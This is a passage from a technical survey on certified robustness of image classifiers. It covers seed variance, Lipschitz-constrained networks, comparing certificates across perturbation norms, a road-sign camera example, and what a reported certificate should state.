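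Researchers also commonly tune these settings on test images. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main experiments to stay comparable with earlier work, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using images held out from the training set. The resulting Pareto fronts were worse in every case, so published accuracies are probably too high.

Certified accuracy can also vary widely with the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN could certify an average of 54.3% of 100 images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst seeds were 83 points apart.

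Le and Cao point out that this spread exceeds the largest improvement in eleven papers on certified robustness, which was 9.85 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, which does not control how tight the bounds are. Certified training controls the bounds directly, and its results appear to vary much less. Over three seeds at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 35.78% ± 0.15 for AD-CERT and 35.05% ± 0.90 for MTL-IBP.

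Even this smaller variation matters at 8/255, where all the ReLU methods in the table are within 0.6 points of each other. De Palma trained six networks per method and found that CC-Dist had clearly higher verified accuracy than the same method without a teacher at 2/255 (64.43% against 63.51%), but not at 8/255. Seed variation is much too small to explain the gain of about 9 points over IBP at 2/255, though better tuning of IBP would reduce that gain.

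### Networks with a built-in limit

SortNet has the highest verified accuracy at 8/255 and can be certified without a relaxation. Its layers compute distances between values in a way that makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz for the ℓ∞ norm, so no score can change by more than the largest pixel change. If the top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, the prediction is certified at radius ε. De Palma takes SortNet's lead as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255. SortNet is much less competitive at 2/255, so the Lipschitz constraint has a drawback too.

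Most 1-Lipschitz networks use the ℓ2 norm instead. Moving the input by a distance r then moves the vector of scores by at most r. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, which reduces the margin by √2 r. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certified radius as

margin / √2,

where the margin is the one over the closest rival. One run of the network provides it, with no verifier and no time limit.

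The limit has to hold throughout training. A penalty added to the loss can push each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths, but it doesn't guarantee that the matrix becomes orthogonal. Most designs instead compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives a valid matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. LipNeXt instead changes the optimiser so that every step gives another orthogonal matrix.

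A network with a small Lipschitz constant still has tiny certified radii if it gives every class nearly the same score, so training penalises margins below √2 ε. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Plain ReLU layers can use only part of the change in output that the Lipschitz bound allows. To compute |x|, a network can first form x/√2 and −x/√2, which preserves length. ReLUs then set one of the two values to zero, and an output layer whose weight vector has length 1 can recover only |x|/2. The GroupSort activation instead sorts the two values, and their difference divided by √2 is exactly |x|. Networks built with GroupSort can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Adding connections that carry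 a layer's input past its ReLUs also removes this obstacle.

Other limits remain. Ordinary attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Certified accuracy also depends heavily on training data, and doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points. The certificate is also unsound if the code underestimates the Lipschitz constant. The power method, a common algorithm, approaches a matrix's largest stretching factor from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an attack that made one published certifier certify 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although nearly all of them had adversarial examples within that distance.

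### Training for one set, certifying on another

Training for different perturbation sets can favour different solutions. Suppose two linear classifiers of 100-pixel images have the same nominal margin, but the first uses only one pixel, with weight 1, and the second gives every pixel a weight of 0.1. An ℓ2 change of length r can lower either margin by at most r, so training for an ℓ2 ball favours neither classifier. A change within a box of radius ε can lower the first margin by up to ε and the second by up to 10ε, so training for the box favours the first. However, the first is more fragile when a single pixel changes, since changing one pixel by up to 1 can lower its margin by 1 but the second's by only 0.1.

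Tightness may transfer between perturbation models better than robustness does. In the one-pixel tests by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, training the ConvSmall digit network on PGD examples let top-t certify many more images, although slightly fewer were truly robust. If those PGD examples came from a box, as they usually do, training for the box tightened the one-pixel bounds without making the network more robust to one-pixel changes.

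The main benchmarks train and certify on the same box, so they do not settle the question. Mao and colleagues restrict CTBENCH to the ℓ∞ norm because, they say, no scalable deterministic certified training exists for other norms. That claim seems too strong unless it is meant to exclude 1-Lipschitz networks, which provide deterministic ℓ2 certificates.

They tested their digit networks on 15 other kinds of image corruption, measuring accuracy without certificates. Certified training improved accuracy on many of them compared with ordinary training, and it did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges. Neither certified nor adversarial training helped with brightness changes. A box of radius ε contains every brightness shift of up to ε, but training on it gives no guarantee for a larger shift, even one that leaves the digit readable.

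## How should certificates for different perturbation sets be compared?

A proof for one perturbation set also covers every subset of it. If one certified set contains another, the larger set is therefore the stronger certificate, and *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) defines a superior certificate this way. Counterexamples carry over to larger sets instead, because an input that fools the network in one set also belongs to every set that contains that one.

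Shrinking the perturbation set never lowers the true smallest margin and can raise it, so a network can look better simply because its certificate covers a smaller set. A higher certified bound therefore does not by itself make a certificate stronger.

When neither perturbation set contains the other, Eiras and colleagues compare their volumes using a "proxy radius", the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set. The set with the larger volume may still leave out changes that the other covers, as with unequal pixel budgets.

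### When a smaller set gets a worse bound

Restricting a perturbation set to a subset never lowers the true minimum margin, but it may lower a computed bound. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that shrinking the input box never widens the output intervals under plain interval propagation. CROWN lacks this property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives the example of a single ReLU, for which CROWN's lower bound is 0 on [−3, 2] but −1 on the smaller interval [−1, 2]. This happens because CROWN's fixed rule for the lower line gives slope 0 on the first interval and slope 1 on the second.

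A verifier can certify robustness on one perturbation set and fail on a smaller set inside it. Suppose a white pixel has the value x = 1, so it can only get darker, and the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(10x − 8). If the pixel can darken by at most 0.5, the ReLU's input ranges over [−3, 2] and CROWN certifies a margin of at least 0.5. If it can darken by at most 0.3, the range is [−1, 2] and CROWN's lower bound is −0.5, so it fails to certify robustness. The first certificate also covers the smaller change, so the user can ignore the second result.

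The problem also affects searches for the largest certified radius. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier can find this radius by bisection, halving the range of candidates with each call. Bisection assumes that every radius below a certified one can also be certified. With CROWN, a search that started at 0.3 would continue only to smaller radii and miss the proof at 0.5.

If the neurons' intervals shrink along with the perturbation set, each new triangle relaxation lies inside the old one, so the best bound from the triangles cannot get looser. Searching over slopes, as α-CROWN does, should therefore remove most of these reversals.

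### Converting between norms

For images with d values, an ℓp ball of radius r contains the ℓq ball of the same radius if q is at most p. If q is larger than p, the largest ℓq ball inside it has the radius

r × d^(1/q − 1/p).

Cullen and colleagues state this rule as a theorem about attackers who use a different norm from the certificate's. The table applies the rule to CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072.

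| Certified set | Largest ℓ1 ball inside | Largest ℓ2 ball inside | Largest box inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball, radius 2 | 2 | 0.036 | 0.17/255 |
| ℓ2 ball, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| Box, radius 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2/255 |
| Box, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the box of radius 2/255, so a certificate for the ball is stronger than one for the box. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the box has only about 1/64 the radius of the original ball. Certificates for the same ℓ2 ball and the box of radius 8/255 can't be ranked, because each set contains images that the other lacks. This happens whenever the ℓ2 radius lies between the box's radius and √d times that radius, where d is the input dimension.

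Radii with the same value in different norms are easy to confuse. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that its certified ℓ2 radius of 0.05 does not protect against an attacker who can change every feature by 0.05. Protecting against that attacker would require an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 times the square root of the number of features the attacker controls.

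Conversion can lose a lot even when the original certificate is exact. The linear classifier of four-pixel images, with weights 3, −2, 1 and −1 and a margin of 0.5, has an exact ℓ2 radius of 0.129. This converts to a box of radius 0.065, but the classifier is robust over any box of radius below 0.071. Converting the exact box radius back to ℓ2 gives only 0.071, little more than half the true value. A converted radius is a sound lower bound, but this looseness makes it a poor way to judge which of two networks is more robust. It is better to verify both networks directly on the perturbation set that matters.

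### Certifying several norms at once

An attacker may be free to choose the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten image classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that average robustness across several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than for the ℓ∞ box alone. When the attacker could pick the worst norm, the drop was 23.5 points. ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage to networks trained for the box.

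To certify a union of sets, a verifier can check each set separately and count only the images that pass every check. The accuracies for the individual sets don't determine this count. If 70% of images pass for ℓ1 and 60% for the box, anywhere from 30% to 60% can pass both. The certificates must also be for the same classifier, so an ℓ2 certificate for a smoothed classifier can't be combined with a box certificate for its underlying network.

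Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, asked what certificates for an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and a box of radius ε∞ imply about the norms in between. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two sets has the radius

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)).

For MNIST with ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls has radius 0.105, hardly more than the 0.1 from the ℓ∞ ball alone. The convex hull of the union contains a much larger ℓ2 ball. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, that ball's radius is √(ε₁ε∞), which is 0.316 here and doesn't shrink as the number of pixels grows.

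The hull is safe if the margins are linear, because a linear function takes its minimum over the hull at a point of the original sets. For a network with ReLUs, this reasoning can fail. Take the margin

1.1 − x₁ + ReLU(0.5 − x₂).

The margin is at least 0.1 over both the box of radius 1 and the ℓ1 ball of radius 1.5. The input (1.25, 0.5) lies halfway between (1.5, 0) and (1, 1), so it belongs to the convex hull of the two sets, but its margin is −0.15. The hull contains a disc of radius 1.34 around the origin, but the nearest input with a margin of zero is only 1.21 from the origin.

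Croce and Hein therefore apply the hull only within the region around an image where no ReLU changes state. For each of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, they measure the distances from the image to the boundary of this region and to the decision boundary, and use the smaller one. Their training method, MMR-Universal, pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training images. The table shows its results on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, against an attacker who can choose a perturbation from an ℓ1 ball, an ℓ2 ball or a box.

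| Images | ℓ1, ℓ2 and box radii | Certified for all three | Survive all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 47.1% | 56.5% |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 35.4% | 36.2% |

Most of the other training methods produced networks with almost no images certified for the union, but those networks weren't necessarily less robust. On MNIST, a network trained with provable bounds for the box alone had no certified images, yet 95.2% of images survived every attack, more than with MMR-Universal. MMR-Universal has a clearer advantage on the traffic signs, because it certified a larger share of images than the share that survived attack on any of the other networks except one.

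*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the hull to justify training only against ℓ1 and box attacks, in the hope that ℓ2 robustness will follow, but this provides no certificate. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) trains on certified bounds for ℓ2 and the box together. It points out that the error for the union can't be lower than the larger of the separate errors, and is higher when the two kinds of failure affect different images.

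### Choosing a set for a road-sign camera

Suppose a camera reads road signs from colour images of 48 × 48 pixels, or 6,912 values. The light varies, the sensor adds a little noise, and someone may put a sticker on a sign. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites such patches, which made a classifier read stop signs as speed limits.

A single box can't usefully cover all three, because it would have to include every possible image to allow for a sticker that could appear anywhere. The engineer has to consider more specific sets.

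| Set | What a proof covers | What it leaves out | Suitable method | What drives the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of radius 2/255 | Noise of up to 2/255 in each value, in any pattern | Larger lighting changes, stickers | Linear bounds with branch and bound | Number of unstable neurons |
| ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 | Typical Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 | Brightness shifts above 1.5/255, most stickers | Lipschitz bounds, SDP-CROWN or smoothing | Special training, network size or number of samples |
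| Shared brightness shift of up to 40/255 | Every uniform shift in that range | Shadows across part of the sign, noise, stickers | A linear layer before the network, with input splitting | Number of parameters and pieces |
| One 5 × 5 patch | Any sticker that fits inside it, at any position | Larger or additional stickers, changes elsewhere | One box proof per position | 1,936 positions, each with 75 free values |

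The brightness proof is the most relevant to everyday lighting and should take little computation. An ℓ2 ball that covered the same shifts would need a radius of 13, far larger than any method certified in the earlier comparisons. The patch proof addresses the sticker, but its 25 pixels are only about 1% of the image, so the engineer should first measure how large realistic stickers appear to the camera.

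For sensor noise, one could instead prove that a mistake is sufficiently unlikely. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on this probability by splitting the input space. On one aircraft collision-avoidance network, it put the share of unsafe inputs between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. But on an income-prediction task, it took less than 30 minutes with seven inputs and more than an hour with eight. This method can't handle independent noise on 6,912 values, so a small box is more practical if the noise has a known limit.

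Separate proofs of robustness to two kinds of change don't cover both happening together. In the four-pixel linear classifier, a brightness shift of up to 0.3 can lower the margin from 0.5 to 0.2, and independent noise of up to 0.04 can lower it to 0.22. Neither can change the classification alone, but together they can, because they can lower the margin to −0.08.

Noise and changing light affect a real camera at the same time, so they belong in one set, with a brightness parameter and a small independent change for each pixel. Adding the patch means repeating the proof for all 1,936 positions. If the verifier also splits the brightness range into ten pieces, each image needs 19,360 proofs, which take about 32 minutes at a tenth of a second each. That is practical for a sample of test images but not while the car is moving. A sensible plan is to certify light and noise together on the full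 test set, add the patch on a sample, and state that the certificates don't cover stickers larger than the patch.

None of these proofs extends to signs unlike those in the test set. In the competition report, Ladner and colleagues describe a network that, without any attack, classified 96.45% of German traffic signs correctly but only 81.50% of Chinese ones. Their benchmark for these networks covers only perturbation boxes around images of German signs.

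### Do norm-bounded certificates improve security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may offer "security theater", because people can mistake a narrow guarantee for general protection and neglect other defences. A model's wrong answers and inputs that have already been altered can also be certified, and an attacker can switch to another norm. Certified radii can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to trusted users. Hiding the radii helps less if the attacker has the network and can run the same verifier.

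Mangal and colleagues defend norm-bounded certificates as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. No attack within the certified radius can push accuracy below the verified accuracy, provided the true label never changes within that radius. New attacks often break defences that researchers have tested but not certified. Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing. Asking a second network to judge would not help, because an attacker could fool both.

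They also consider a system that checks each input at radius ε as it arrives and declines to answer if the check fails. If an attacker moves an image by at most ε and the altered image passes, the attack cannot have changed the answer, because the original image lies within ε of the altered one.

This argument and the claim that adversarial examples can be certified make different assumptions about the attacker, which is why they seem to contradict each other. In the two-pixel network, the input (2, 0) gets the same wrong answer under any change smaller than 0.75, so it would pass a check at radius 0.5. An attacker who starts at (0, 0) must be able to move 2 to reach that input, so one limited to 0.5 cannot. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer is stable if the attacker is limited to the certified radius. The disagreement is about whether anyone can know the attacker's limit in practice.

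Mangal and colleagues note another weakness of checking inputs, which is that an attacker can try to make the check fail so that the system refuses to answer. The system is guaranteed to answer after any change of up to ε only if the original image is robust out to 2ε, because the altered image must itself be robust out to ε. The check must also be fast, and in their view only Lipschitz bounds are fast enough.

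The minimum-requirement argument works best when the attacker can edit individual pixels. The attacker could then use any counterexample in a tiny box, so a network that has one isn't secure. If the only threat is a change in lighting, a counterexample with independent pixel changes may be irrelevant. Robustness within the box is also weaker evidence of security than a failure there is of insecurity, since the real threat may include much more than the box.

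Mangal and colleagues report that better ℓp robustness can also improve robustness to other changes. This is an empirical tendency, so users should check whether it holds for their own threat. The paper also reports that methods for ℓp balls work for transformations when the ball limits parameters such as the rotation angle. This supports a compromise between the two positions, which is to keep formal proofs but choose sets that describe the threat more closely.

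### What a reported certificate should state

Cullen and colleagues complain that published results rarely give users enough detail to choose between methods. They praise the verification competition for running tools under controlled conditions, but note that it doesn't compare smoothing or Lipschitz methods. In 2026 the competition ran every tool on equally priced cloud machines with the same time limits, and accounted for differences in start-up time.

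To make a certificate comparable with others, a report should state:

- which classifier it covers, including any preprocessing and whether it is the original network or a smoothed version;
- the exact perturbation set, with its norm or formula, radius, pixel scale, clipping and, where relevant, patch shape or interpolation method;
- whether the proof excludes every incorrect class or only one rival;
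- which images the authors tested and whether they removed easy or already broken ones, as several competition benchmarks do;
- how many images the classifier got wrong, how many the verifier certified, how many an attack broke and how many remain undecided;
- whether the guarantee is certain or statistical, and for a statistical one, the confidence level and whether it applies to each image or only on average;
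- the time limit, hardware, memory and total computing time, including any special training;
- the verifier's version, its numerical precision and the software that runs the deployed network.

The last item matters because implementation errors can make a certificate false. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in one published certifier, two programming bugs and one caused by floating-point arithmetic. Because of one bug, the certifier miscalculated Lipschitz constants for networks with small weights, so someone could publish a fragile network that the tool would certify as robust. Szász and colleagues showed that rounding in the deployed network can also undermine a proof. Without the version and environment, users cannot tell whether a known flaw affects a particular certificate.
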